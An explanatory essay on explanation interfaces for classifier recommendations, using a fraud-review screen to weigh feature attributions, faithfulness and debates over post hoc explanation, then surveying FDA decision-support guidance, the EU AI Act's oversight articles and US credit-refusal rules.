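# Explanation Interfaces for Classifier Recommendations: What Partial Transparency Can and Cannot Tell an Operator

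## What an explanation interface shows an operator

An explanation interface is the part of a computer system that shows a user something about how the system reached an output. Most accompany a classifier, a model that assigns an input to a category, such as fraudulent or legitimate, and usually gives a score as well. The operator is the person who receives the result and may accept or override it. Modern classifiers are often too complex for anyone to follow from input to output, so the interface gives a partial account, such as a list of the factors that most affected the result or a short written reason. People disagree about whether this is enough for the operator to judge a recommendation.

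### A payment under review

*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) describes fraud review at one large online merchant, where a classifier scores each card payment from 0 to 1000. Payments that score under 500, which were 82.1% of the total, go through without review. The system automatically rejects payments that score above 617, which were 3.2%. The classifier supplies only the score, so someone at the company has to choose these thresholds. Payments between the thresholds go to a human analyst, along with some that the merchant's own rules flag.

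The analyst sees the billing and delivery addresses, the goods, the location and type of the device, and the history of the card or account. Next to these, the screen shows the score and the six factors with the largest weight in it, coloured red if they pushed the score towards fraud and green if they pulled it away. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar screen with professional fraud reviewers, among others. That screen adds short reasons in plain language, which software generates from the factor weights.

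Suppose an order for two phones scores 560. The red factors are a device new to the shop, a delivery address that differs from the billing address, an express courier and a late hour. The green ones are a four-year-old account and a long record of undisputed purchases. A line of text reads "new device and unfamiliar address". The analyst can approve the order and risk losing the phones, or decline it and risk losing a good customer. She can also escalate it to a senior colleague, who may ring the customer and will probably get the answer right, but this takes much longer.

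Commercial products follow the same pattern. Bolt's *Risk scores*, a help page for merchants, describes a score from 0 to 1000, shown with its top three factors and a link to the rest. According to Stripe's *Risk insights*, its system evaluates hundreds of factors for each payment, and the merchant can click to see more of them than the screen first shows.

### The parts of the display

The six coloured factors form a salient-factor display, or factor display, an element that shows which parts of the input weighed most in an output. They appear to explain why the classifier gave this score. The numbers come from a feature attribution, a method that assigns each input feature a figure for its contribution to one output. Two common families are SHAP, which estimates Shapley values (a feature's average marginal contribution over all orders of adding features), and LIME, which fits a simple linear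 model to the classifier's behaviour near the one input.

For images, the factor display is a heatmap, or saliency map, which colours the regions that the method credits with the output. It appears to show which parts of the image the classifier used. Turek's *Explainable AI*, a set of slides from the US defence research agency DARPA, gives the example of an overhead image that a neural network labelled a solar farm (63%) and a shopping mall (23%). Each label had its own heatmap. An interface that displays only the top label's heatmap doesn't show which regions the method credits with the second label.

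Some interfaces display similar past cases, which seem to show how cases like the current one turned out. *A Controlled LLM Workflow for Evidence-Grounded Diagnosis of Risk Score Differences* (2026) describes a variant for fraud work that sets a payment beside similar ones with different risk scores and highlights the features on which they differ. The analyst still has to work out how those differences fit with the model's behaviour on payments more broadly.

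A counterfactual explanation shows the operator what would have changed the result. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli et al., 2025) gives the example of a refused loan that would have been approved if the applicant's income had been above $3,000. One decision can have several true counterfactual explanations. In another of the paper's examples, the lender tells the applicant about income, job tenure and loan size, but withholds the fact that changing the applicant's gender from female to male would also have led to approval.

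Rationale text is a written reason that comes with a recommendation, and it reads as the system's own account. A template, the classifier or a second model may produce it. Stripe's *Account fraud prevention* mentions "agentic risk insights" that explain an account's risk level. *A Controlled LLM Workflow for Evidence-Grounded Diagnosis of Risk Score Differences* points out that when a language model writes the text from feature attributions, the text may lack whatever the attributions lacked, including patterns across the whole model and the context of the transaction.

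The last item is the confidence figure, which seems to show how sure the model is but is often just the score. In *How can I choose an explainer?*, an earlier study of fraud analysts, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) note that users may take a score near 0 or 1 as a sign that the model is confident. The score's meaning depends on the product. For Stripe's account scores, 90 or higher indicates a probability of over 90% that the account will cause losses. At the merchant that Amarasinghe and colleagues studied, only about 15% of the payments in the review sample were fraudulent, although the scores there ran mostly from 500 to 617. An analyst there who read 560 as a 56% chance of fraud would badly overestimate the risk, and she could not discover the error from the score alone.

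### Partial transparency and faithfulness

All these features offer partial transparency. They show some aspects of how the model produced an output, but not the whole computation. A model is fully interpretable if a person can follow its actual computation from input to output, as they can with an eight-line points table. The merchant's classifier is a random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees. Anyone can read a single tree, but there are too many for a person to follow the whole computation.

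Designers often leave things out of explanations on purpose. Google PAIR's *Explainability + Trust*, a guide for product teams, recommends partial explanations that omit whatever is unknown, highly complex or of no use to the user. Explanations are also partial because of how they are produced. Martens and colleagues observe that many explanation methods are a second algorithm that runs after the classifier and describes it from outside. The six factors the analyst reads come from that second algorithm. It can describe the classifier incorrectly, and the classifier may also have been wrong about the payment.

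Explanations therefore need to be judged by two separate standards. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what drove the model's output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to a person, whether or not it is faithful. Martens and colleagues give the case of a credit explanation that cites "employment stability" when the model does not use it. A loan officer would find that reason sensible and so would be unlikely to question it. Conversely, if a fraud model had come to depend on the length of the customer's surname, a faithful explanation would look absurd, and that absurdity would alert the operator to a problem with the model. A designer who adjusted the display until users found it convincing would remove that warning.

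### Four things an operator may want to know

"Why did it flag this order?" can be a request for quite different pieces of knowledge.

| What the operator wants to know | In the case of the two phones | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| What moved this score? | Which details of the order brought it to 560 | A faithful account of the computation for this input |
| What would the model do if the case were different? | Whether matching addresses would have put it under 500 | Running the model on the altered order |
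| Are the model's grounds sound? | Whether an express courier is really a sign of fraud | Evidence about fraud, from outside the model |
| Is this recommendation right? | Whether the cardholder placed the order | The facts of the case, for instance a call to the customer |

Factor displays show what moved the score. Counterfactual explanations show what the model would do if the case were different, but only for the specific change they describe. Researchers test how well people can predict a model's behavior with forward simulation, in which people see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output. Amarasinghe and colleagues note that hardly anyone has to do this at work. An analyst could learn to predict the classifier's output very well without getting any better at spotting fraud.

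Whether the grounds for a recommendation are sound depends on facts about the world. Suppose a single gang committed much of the fraud in the training data and always used the same express courier. The courier is then a spurious feature, one that correlates with the label in the training data but is not a sound ground for the decision. A faithful display would list the courier in red, but the analyst would need to know something about couriers and gangs to see the problem. Martens and colleagues similarly distinguish why a system refused a person a loan from why that person is not creditworthy. Classifiers often rely on proxies that predict an outcome well without causing it, while readers of explanations tend to expect causes.

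A model can have good reasons for a recommendation and still be wrong about a particular case. A new device and an unfamiliar delivery address are fair reasons for suspicion, but they also fit a customer who has bought a new phone and is sending her sister a present. A model can also be right by luck when its reasons are poor. To judge a recommendation, the operator therefore has to draw on her own knowledge of how much weight the factors deserve in general and of this customer. The display may prompt her to use that knowledge, but it cannot provide it.

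### From readable rules to opaque models

Explanation facilities predate current models. In the 1970s, Stanford researchers built MYCIN, a program that advised physicians on infections using rules taken from medical experts. One rule assigned a certainty of 0.8 to an organism being *Neisseria* if it was gram-negative and round. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, the explanation facility began as a debugging command that printed the current rule in the programming language LISP. The team thought that translating the rule into English would give the physician a "partial justification" for the program's question. In *Methods for Generating Explanations*, Scott, Clancey and colleagues show the later version at work. When the program prompts for whether an infection began in hospital, the physician can type WHY to see the rule that uses the answer and the conditions already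 met. A second WHY moves one step up the chain of reasoning. HOW moves down it, and in one exchange leads back to the physician's own reply four questions earlier.

MYCIN's explanations were faithful, as today's seldom are, because the rule the program printed was the rule it had executed. But Clancey, in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, tried to use those rules to teach medical students and found that the program could state a rule but not justify it. His best-known example is the rule against prescribing tetracycline to children under eight. The drug settles in growing bone and blackens the permanent teeth, but the program contained none of this information. MYCIN could thus show exactly what had affected a result, but not whether the grounds were sound. In the 1970s the team had seen a rule's explanation as documenting why the rule was correct. Clancey (1993), in *Notes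 on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, took the more modest view that such texts are design rationales, which help later readers interpret and improve a rule but do not prove it.

Rule-based systems proved too brittle for real-world complexity, and machine learning models, which build their own internal representations, overtook them. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha describe the agency's response, a four-year programme that began in May 2017. Eleven teams worked on models and interfaces, and a twelfth worked on the psychology of explanation. Some teams looked for models that people could read, and others changed neural networks so that they would learn more explainable features. A third strategy, model induction, which includes LIME, treats the model as a black box and infers a simpler, approximate model from its inputs and outputs. The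 programme called the layer between the model and the user the "explanation interface".

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, DARPA's briefing for prospective contractors (Gunning, 2016), lists six questions that users of the systems of the time could not answer, including "Why did you do that?" and "When can I trust you?" It also lists what users should be able to say once they have explanations, including "I know when to trust you". In the planned tests, an analyst would receive recommendations from a classifier and decide which to pursue and which were false alarms. Evaluators would measure her satisfaction with the explanations separately from her performance at the task. In a brief list of early results, Turek later reported that users preferred to have explanations, that the explanations "engendered appropriate trust", and that incorrect ones made matters worse.

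### The claim under test

The same expectation now appears in ordinary design advice. According to Google PAIR, explanations should let users know when to trust a prediction and when to rely on their own judgement, even where the developers may not know precisely how the system works. The guide suggests that a user who learns what data a model works from may notice that she has critical information the model lacks. Its example is a running app that recommends a route after dark and warns that it does not account for street lighting. In the fraud case, the analyst might see the delivery address in red and recognise it as a hotel the customer has used before.

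The claim is that these displays let an operator tell good recommendations from bad ones without understanding the model. If this is true, operators who see the score and the explanation will more often accept right recommendations and override wrong ones, which is called appropriate reliance, than operators who see the score alone. The comparison has to be with the score alone because the score is already informative. Accepting a wrong recommendation is called overreliance.

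Overall accuracy is not a sufficient test. In an invented example, 85 of 100 recommendations are right and 15 are wrong. With only the score, an analyst accepts 75 of the right ones and overrides 6 of the wrong ones, making 81 good decisions. With a factor display, she accepts 82 of the right ones and overrides 3 of the wrong ones, making 85. Her accuracy has risen, but she now accepts 12 wrong recommendations instead of 9. The display has made her readier to agree and less able to tell good recommendations from bad ones. The claim is false if this happens with real operators, or if they sort recommendations no better than before and merely feel surer of their decisions.

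## Arguments over whether partial transparency is enough

Critics of partial explanations object to them for opposite reasons. Some think the operator needs no explanation, because she already knows from tests or long experience when to rely on the classifier. Others think partial explanations of opaque models mislead her, and that high-stakes decisions call for models that people can interpret. The two sides also mean different things by "enough". An explanation might help her understand the classifier, or justify her in following it, without helping her notice its mistakes.

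### Explanations as idealised models

In 2021 Babic and three co-authors warned readers of *Science* about post hoc explanations in health care, those that a second algorithm adds afterwards. The reasons on the screen need not be the classifier's actual reasons, they wrote, so doctors may come away with "ersatz understanding", a false impression that they grasp how it works. The philosopher Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, calls this the rationalisation objection and restates it in a form that he thinks is harder to answer:

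1. The explanation comes from a model that computes a different function from the classifier.
2. That model reproduces the classifier's outputs imperfectly.
3. A model with both of these features probably gives no significant understanding of the classifier.
4. So post hoc explanations give no significant understanding.

Fleisher accepts the first two premises and rejects the third, because scientific models have the same two features. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, treats gas molecules as though they never interact. They do, but a student who learns the law still understands something new about gases. Biologists use a model that assumes an infinite population and asexual reproduction to explain why vampire bats feed regurgitated blood to hungry neighbours. Philosophers of science call such deliberate falsehoods idealisations. They make a model simple enough to follow, show which factors make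 no difference by setting them to zero, and isolate one causal pattern among many.

In Fleisher's view, LIME idealises a classifier by replacing its complex function with a linear one, leaving out features of little local importance, and concentrating on small changes to the input, the kind a loan applicant could actually make. He argues that idealised models can give real understanding, and concludes that explanation methods can too, because they produce idealised models of classifiers. He cites a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, a fault that LIME's output exposed.

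Fleisher concludes only that understanding is possible, and concedes that LIME and SHAP can rank different features as most important for the same output, that some methods fail under deliberate attack, and that successful uses may currently be rare.

Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, accepts the comparison with science and asks when a distortion is legitimate. Her example of a bad one is a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution, which assumed that deposits from roads spread only five kilometres while those from farms travelled much further. The assumption saved computation but put too much of the blame on farms. On the theory of idealisation she adopts, a model may distort only what makes no difference to the result. She turns this into tests that an explanation could pass or fail. If *b* is the classifier and *e* the explanation model, they are:

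- **Map:** *b(x) = e(x)* for every input *x*. The two models always give the same output.
- **Elimination:** *b(X − Y) = b(X)* for every set *Y* of features that the explanation treats as irrelevant, where *X* is the full set of input features. Removing what the explanation leaves out does not change the decision.
- **Prob:** one of these rules holds with a probability above some threshold *t*.

In the case of the two phones, suppose the display omits the order's value. Under the elimination rule, the classifier should still send the order to review when it has no access to that value.

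By these standards, Sullivan finds that the leading methods currently fail. In one comparison she cites, the best method only approached 85% agreement with the model it explained, and LIME often scored lower. She knows of no experiment that tests elimination directly, but Slack and colleagues made LIME and SHAP hide the feature that mattered most to a classifier, which suggests that neither method would reliably pass such a test. A probability of 0.8 may suit a developer looking for bugs, but it suits an operator less well, who wants the actual reason for this decision rather than the most probable one.

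Sullivan also points out that the ideal gas law works partly because its users know enough physics to see where the idealisations lie. They know, for instance, that it breaks down at high pressure. A fraud analyst seldom knows the corresponding limits of a factor display. LIME might give an order's value almost no weight because one phone more or less would barely change the score, although ten would change it a great deal. An analyst who concluded from the low weight that the order's value doesn't affect the score would be wrong, and nothing on the screen would warn her.

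Fleisher's defence also concerns only how an explanation represents the classifier. Sullivan separates this from the question of how the classifier represents the world, so even a display that passed all her tests would not establish whether the cardholder placed the order.

### The comparison with human advisers

The analyst also takes advice from senior colleagues, and she has no access to the workings of their brains. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that critics of opaque systems hold machines to a standard that people do not meet. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, sets out their reasoning in order to oppose it:

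1. Opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers.
2. If they are, then it is a mistake to worry that opaque AI should be more transparent.
3. So the worry is a mistake.

Much of the evidence for the first premise comes from psychology. In one experiment, Johansson and colleagues asked people which of two photographed faces they found more attractive, then secretly handed them the other photograph and asked them to justify their choice. Most did not notice the switch and sincerely gave reasons for a choice they had not made. Zerilli and colleagues add that a judge who has settled on a fair outcome may then look for a precedent to support it.

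They still favour a legal right to explanations, but they argue that explanations of software should give reasons rather than describe the machinery. If Mary stays in on Saturday because she is saving for a house, her friends accept that reason without asking about her neurons. In a later article, Zerilli writes that an explanation in this style will often be sufficient for assessing whether an automated decision is justified, if it can "track the system's behaviour". Rationale text that mentions a customer's unfamiliar address fails this condition if the classifier would have given the same score to a familiar one.

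One reply to the first premise is that human reasons do more than report what went on in someone's head. Some philosophers of mind hold that a person who gives a reason also commits herself to acting on it, and later experiments on switched photographs fit this view. When researchers showed people the same pair of faces again, they tended to choose the one they had defended, even though they had not originally picked it. At work, other people enforce such commitments. A colleague who says she declined an order because of the express courier will have to explain why if she approves a similar order tomorrow. Her stated reason therefore helps others predict what she will do, even if it was inaccurate when she gave it. A classifier, by contrast, does not adjust its later scores to fit the explanation shown with an earlier one.

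With a colleague, the analyst can also ask follow-up questions, remember how past advice turned out, and draw on a fair idea of which mistakes people make. Machine errors are harder to anticipate, as when Tesla's driving software mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light. The comparison shows that an adviser can be useful without disclosing its inner workings, but not that six coloured factors can replace everything else an analyst uses to judge a colleague's advice.

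### Checking the answer against the case

Two computer scientists, Fok and Weld, judge an explanation by whether it helps a person verify the answer. This standard is based on the operator's job, which is to decide whether a recommendation is right. If an explanation points her to evidence she can examine herself, she can do that job without knowing how the model works. A program that solves a maze, for example, can draw its route on the plan. Anyone can then check that the line runs from entrance to exit without crossing a wall, whatever method the program used to find it.

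On this view, faithfulness hardly matters. Suppose the fraud screen showed a note that the delivery address also appears on an undisputed order from last year, with a link to that order. The note would help the analyst because she could open the order and check, even if it had played no part in the score of 560. The explanation "new device and unfamiliar address" may be perfectly faithful, but it repeats facts already on her screen.

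Buijsman (2026) argues in *Accuracy is not all you need!* that people stop paying attention when checking is laborious, so an explanation that reduces the effort should keep them alert. He cites two studies in which task-specific explanations reduced overreliance.

However, many recommendations cannot be checked easily. Organisations often use a classifier because nobody can yet observe the outcome, such as whether a borrower will repay. The analyst can confirm that the device is new and the address unfamiliar, and still not know who placed the order. Checking the listed evidence also does not reveal evidence that the list omits. If every listed item is true and points towards fraud, she may confirm them all and decline a good customer. Verification is thus a demanding standard, and Fok and Weld use it mainly to criticise explanations, which in their view seldom make an answer easier to verify.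 Their argument supports partial transparency only for tasks where the right answer is easier to recognise than to find.

### Decisions at speed

Some operators have only seconds. A NATO conference paper sets aside the question of whether operators understand the algorithm, on the assumption that in fast operations only the interface matters. Spelled out, the argument is roughly this:

1. Under severe time pressure, an operator acts on what the display shows her.
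2. She has no time to think about the algorithm behind the display.
3. So designers can concentrate on the display and disregard her understanding of the algorithm.

The conclusion does not follow from the two premises, though both are plausible. The second premise is about the moment of decision. An operator who has no time to think about the algorithm at that moment may still act on what she learned about it in training, for instance that it often misclassifies a certain kind of target in bad light.

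Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, shows why a display alone gives operators little support when they must act quickly. He cites an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who compared two heatmaps of the same photograph of a dog. One marked the evidence that the animal was a Siberian husky and the other the evidence that it was a transverse flute, yet the two were remarkably similar. An operator who has watched a system perform well, and has come to read its explanations as justifications, is unlikely to spot a flawed one during an engagement. Richer explanations might expose the flaw, but they take longer to read and may require an engineer's training.

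Wood himself argues that explanations mainly serve the engineers who design a system and investigate its failures, while the people who deploy it need to be able to predict what it will do. He gives the example of a drone that maps a network of tunnels. Nobody can list its actions in advance, because nobody knows what it will meet, but the same is true of a soldier on the same mission. The operator needs to know how the drone will behave if it meets a given obstacle, and she learns that by training with the particular system, ideally as part of a settled team. Wood fears that explanations could undermine this training, because commanders may assume that anyone who can read the explanations can operate the system. And if a weapon acts without supervision, nobody is there to read an explanation during the mission.

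Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, develops the idea by comparing opaque systems to working dogs. He proposes that people see themselves as the "handlers" of these systems rather than their users. A dog handler can learn when to rely on her dog without knowing how it tracks a scent. Wood admits that the analogy is imperfect and distinguishes reliability and capability from the moral side of trust. A targeting system might find enemy vehicles very reliably but take no account of the civilians beside them.

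Predictability helps an operator handle errors that follow a pattern she has learned. For example, if she knows the system does badly in fog, she can override it there. But predictability does not help with an isolated error in conditions where the system normally does well. Wood also acknowledges that systems that adapt to new situations can still surprise their users. Operators therefore have the least experience with the system in unfamiliar conditions, where they most need to know whether to intervene.

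### Tested reliability in place of explanation

A more general case against requiring explanations comes from medical ethics. London (2019) notes that medicine has often lacked a theory of why its treatments work. He argues that choosing an explainable system over a more accurate opaque one would leave some patients' diseases undiagnosed and put other patients through needless tests. Durán and Jongsma (2021) defend a similar view, computational reliabilism. They hold that a doctor may trust the chemotherapy dose a system proposes if the system is reliable, and they say their account "makes no attempts to solve" the problem of opacity.

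Reliability here depends on a system's test performance, on how people specified, programmed and maintained it, and on whether experts think its inputs are relevant to its output. Software that rated people's criminality from their faces would fail this standard even if it did well on a test set, because experts have no reason to think that faces indicate criminality.

Buijsman reads these positions as a single argument about outcomes. A procedure is justified if it leads to the right result often enough, and a more accurate classifier leads to the right result more often, so accuracy justifies using a classifier whether or not anyone can explain it. He disputes the second step because a person makes the final decision, and the accuracy of that decision can differ from the classifier's.

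He cites an experiment in which people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive, with advice from a system that was right 86% of the time. They scored 55.5% on their own and 53.9% with the advice, because they kept their first answer in 72% of disagreements. In a study of 181 professional recruiters, those with an 85% accurate system did worse than those with a 75% accurate one, apparently because they relied on it too heavily and made less effort. In both studies, the classifier's accuracy alone would have been a misleading guide to how well people performed with its help.

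These studies weaken the reliability view, but they don't show that explanations would have helped. Buijsman acknowledges that in most experiments factor displays and counterfactuals improved people's reliance little or not at all. He replies that those displays also failed to improve people's ability to predict the system, so the experiments provide little evidence about what real understanding would achieve. This is a fair defence of understanding, but not of the displays operators have now. He also accepts that if an opaque system still produces better outcomes, there is no outcome-based objection to using it.

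The reliability view has another limit, which matters more for the operator. A record of 95% accuracy may justify her in accepting a recommendation, but it applies equally to all 100 on her list, so she cannot use it to identify the five she should override. If accuracy were all that mattered and she had no information of her own about the cases, she should accept every recommendation, and it would be hard to say why the organisation employs her to review them.

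A different reply rests on procedural justice, the idea that people are owed a certain kind of treatment whatever the result. Meyerson and Mackenzie hold that defendants must have the chance to speak and present evidence even where the court would reach the right verdict without hearing them. Vredenburgh applies a similar principle to algorithms, arguing that people need explanations to pursue their goals within a system of rules and to hold others to account for mistakes. Lazar holds that people who exercise power through AI must be able to justify that power to those subject to it. A customer whose order the shop has declined may want to know what the system got wrong about her, and may not care that it is right 95% of the time.

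Buijsman accepts these reasons too. He says that information about a system's aims, error rates and biases would let people object to the system as a whole, but not to the reasoning in their own case. Since current methods cannot properly explain opaque systems, he recommends that organisations avoid having a person merely check a system's outputs, and instead give opaque systems supporting roles so that she can explain the final decision without referring to them. A factor display would not meet this requirement by itself, since it explains the score but does not justify the refusal.

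### Models that people can read

Rudin (2019) would abandon post hoc explanation for high-stakes decisions altogether. Her argument has a logical part and an empirical part:

1. If an explanation reproduced everything the opaque model computes, it could replace the model.
2. An explanation that does not do so must misrepresent the model for some inputs.
3. In many high-stakes tasks, a model that people can read is about as accurate as an opaque one.
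4. So in those tasks organisations should use the readable model.

The second premise is too strong if "misrepresent" includes leaving things out. "The unfamiliar address raised this score" can be true without fully describing the classifier. An explanation method can also be wrong about many payments and right about this one, and Sullivan notes that the elimination rule can hold for some decisions and fail for others. The practical worry remains that the operator can't tell from the screen which explanations are faulty, whereas with a readable model she sees the actual computation.

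Whether the third premise holds depends on the task. Fleisher reports that many developers consider deep neural networks significantly more accurate for tasks such as image recognition and translation. Buijsman cites several studies that found no clear trade-off between accuracy and explainability. Where readable models match opaque ones, Rudin's case is strong, because the operator gets a faithful account without losing accuracy. Even then, being able to read a model's grounds does not show that they are sound, as MYCIN's tetracycline rule illustrates.

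Ghassemi and co-authors (2021) share Rudin's distrust of post hoc explanations, but they recommend thorough validation of the system, which puts them close to London on what hospitals should do. They call it a "false hope" that current explanation methods can support decisions about individual patients. A doctor looks at a heatmap to decide whether to believe the output for a patient, but she has no assurance that the heatmap is right for that patient. It may also mark the correct part of the lung without showing what the classifier found there, and she is likely to assume it found what she would have looked for herself.

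Ghassemi is also one of the nearly fifty researchers who wrote a broader critique, *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026). It presents the objection as a dilemma. If the second model, built to explain the first, is completely faithful, then the first was never a black box and needs no post hoc explanation. Otherwise the second model is unfaithful, or nobody knows how faithful it is. The paper also cites a review of 34 explanation systems in which most explanations were shallow. Interactive explanations helped users most in understanding a system, but designers used them least.

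Afroogh and colleagues want qualified experts to test a system's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes, and to certify its performance, in place of post hoc explanation. They call this verification, but Fok and Weld want the operator to be able to verify a single answer, while certification concerns the system's general record. Certification would keep bad systems away from operators, but like the reliability view, it doesn't identify which of a good system's predictions are wrong.

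The two sides of this debate agree more than their slogans suggest. Fleisher's snow example, Wood's troubleshooting engineers, and the debugging that Afroogh and colleagues accept as useful all involve specialists who can examine many outputs and change the system. The two sides disagree mostly about whether partial transparency is enough for an operator judging a single case.

### What each position predicts

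Several of these arguments depend on how people behave, so experiments can test them. The basic test compares operators with and without an explanation on cases with known answers. In *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024) propose defining understanding in terms of human abilities. An experimenter using that definition would measure what people can do with an explanation rather than whether it makes them feel they understand.

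The procedural argument is an exception. It concerns what people are owed, so no result about accuracy could refute it. The other arguments imply the predictions below, whether or not their proponents have stated them this way.

| Position | What an experiment should find | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations are useful idealisations | Faithful displays help operators predict the classifier and override more of its errors, especially if they know where the display breaks down | Operators predict the classifier better but catch no more errors |
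| Machines need be no more transparent than people | With equal accuracy and similar reasons, operators catch a classifier's errors about as often as a colleague's | Operators catch the colleague's errors much more often |
| An explanation need only help the operator check the answer | Explanations help where they make checking easier, whether or not they are faithful | Displays help equally where they offer nothing to check |
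| In fast operations only the interface matters | Under time pressure, a better display improves decisions and teaching operators about the algorithm does not | Operators who know the algorithm's weaknesses catch more errors with the same display |
| Tested reliability is enough | Final decisions improve as the classifier becomes more accurate, and explanations add nothing | A more accurate classifier leads to equal or worse decisions |
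| Predictability and teamwork matter more than explanations | Operators with long practice on one system and no explanations do better than newcomers with explanations | Newcomers with explanations match the experienced operators |
| High-stakes uses need readable models | At equal accuracy, operators catch more errors with a readable model than with an opaque model and a factor display | Operators catch no more errors with the readable model |
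| Explanations give false reassurance | Displays make operators more confident and more willing to accept wrong recommendations as well as right ones | Displays increase acceptance of right recommendations only |

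## What laws and official guidance ask operators to understand

Several laws assume that a partial explanation can help people check or understand a decision. A US statute exempts some medical software from device regulation if clinicians can check the grounds for its recommendations. US lenders must give reasons when they refuse credit, and EU law entitles people to some explanation of automated decisions about them. Most of these rules don't cover a fraud analyst reviewing a shop's orders, because declining an order is not refusing credit, and the EU's AI Act excludes fraud detection from its high-risk category for credit scoring. The rules matter more to doctors and loan officers, who must also judge a recommendation from a partial explanation.

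### Medical software that a clinician can check

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. In 2016 the 21st Century Cures Act took some decision-support software out of the legal definition of a device, so companies can sell it without FDA review. To qualify, the software must meet four criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart trace.
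2. It works from medical information, such as symptoms, laboratory results and clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. Its purpose includes enabling the professional to "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that she does not rely primarily on them.

The first criterion rules out any program that draws a heatmap over an X-ray, however good the heatmap is. The fourth criterion depends on what the maker intends the software to do, and the statute does not mention measured results.

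The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (revised on 6 January 2026 and reissued with a small correction on 29 January) is non-binding guidance that explains how the agency interprets the test. It recommends that makers meet the fourth criterion by stating the intended users and patients, identifying the input data, and describing in plain language how they developed and validated the algorithm, including the general method, the data and the results of clinical studies. All this can go in the labelling. The output itself should give the relevant facts about the patient and flag anything unknown, such as a missing or unexpected value.

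One of the guidance's examples shows that a list of important factors matters too. A program trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites suggests follow-up after a mammogram. It fails the fourth criterion because it does not adequately disclose its inputs or describe its datasets, and because it gives the doctor no way to understand "the key variables that influenced the recommendations". A list of important factors would fix only the last of these three problems.

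How much a doctor can review depends on the software. In another example, a program matches patients with kidney failure to published treatment guidelines and shows how each patient meets the criteria. The doctor can open the guideline and check the match herself, which is close to the standard that Fok and Weld proposed. If the software is a machine-learning model without such a guideline, she can read about its training data, its validation results and the variables that weighed most. These help her learn how reliable the model is in general and roughly what influenced this output, but they don't establish whether the output is right for this patient. The guidance still lists "AI/ML techniques" among the methods a maker may describe, and applies the same test to them.

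The guidance also recommends that the doctor be able to see how the software applied its logic to the patient. That implies the explanation should be faithful to what the software did, but the agency sets no standard for how closely a display of factors must match the model's computation.

The FDA is firmer about time and does not accept that software for urgent decisions can meet the fourth criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review anything. It adds that urgency increases automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated suggestion. The NATO argument started from the same lack of time, but the FDA treats it as a reason to regulate the software as a device. The previous guidance, from 2022, placed this limit under the third criterion. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out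 that the agency has moved it without settling which decisions count as time-critical.

The revision is more permissive about software that offers only one recommendation. The FDA now says it will not enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. A doctor who sees a single option cannot compare it with alternatives, so must rely more on the explanation. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) report in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the FDA issued these changes without seeking public comment, and that its commissioner presented them as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation".

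### Operators under the AI Act

The main duties in the EU's AI Act concern high-risk systems, which include those that assess people's creditworthiness. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, from the deployer, which uses it. When a bank buys a scoring system, the bank is the deployer and the loan officer is its employee.

Article 13 sets out the provider's duties to the bank. The European Commission's *Article 13* page states that a high-risk system must be transparent enough for deployers to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". It must come with instructions that state its purpose, its accuracy and the known circumstances that could reduce that accuracy. The instructions must also describe the system's ability to provide information "relevant to explain its output", but only "where applicable", so a provider could argue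 that a system with good instructions and no factor display complies. The article requires the instructions to be correct and complete but does not set the same requirement for the explanation of an individual score.

Article 14 concerns the loan officer. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Holistic AI's *EU AI Act human oversight*, a compliance company's guide, notes that the adopted text lists five abilities that the overseer must have. She must be able to:

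- understand the system's capacities and limitations well enough to notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly, using whatever interpretation tools are available
- disregard or override the output in a particular case
- stop the system.

The US directive on autonomous weapons similarly calls for interfaces that trained operators can readily understand.

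This list comes closer than Article 13 to describing appropriate reliance, but an officer with all five abilities may still be unable to tell which of today's applicants the model has misclassified. Article 26 makes the bank responsible for choosing overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, so the bank has to supply much of what the screen can't provide.

Articles 13 and 14 do not apply yet. They were due to take effect for systems like this one on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit scoring and recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. Systems already on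 the market by those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

The Omnibus did not change the wording of either article, but it weakened a related duty in Article 4. That article used to require organisations to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it sufficiently. Organisations must now "support the development" of that knowledge, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

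### Reasons for refusing credit

US credit law requires explanations for rejected applicants. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses an application must give the applicant the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Saying that she failed to reach the required score is not enough. According to the official commentary on the regulation, more than four reasons are unlikely to help her.

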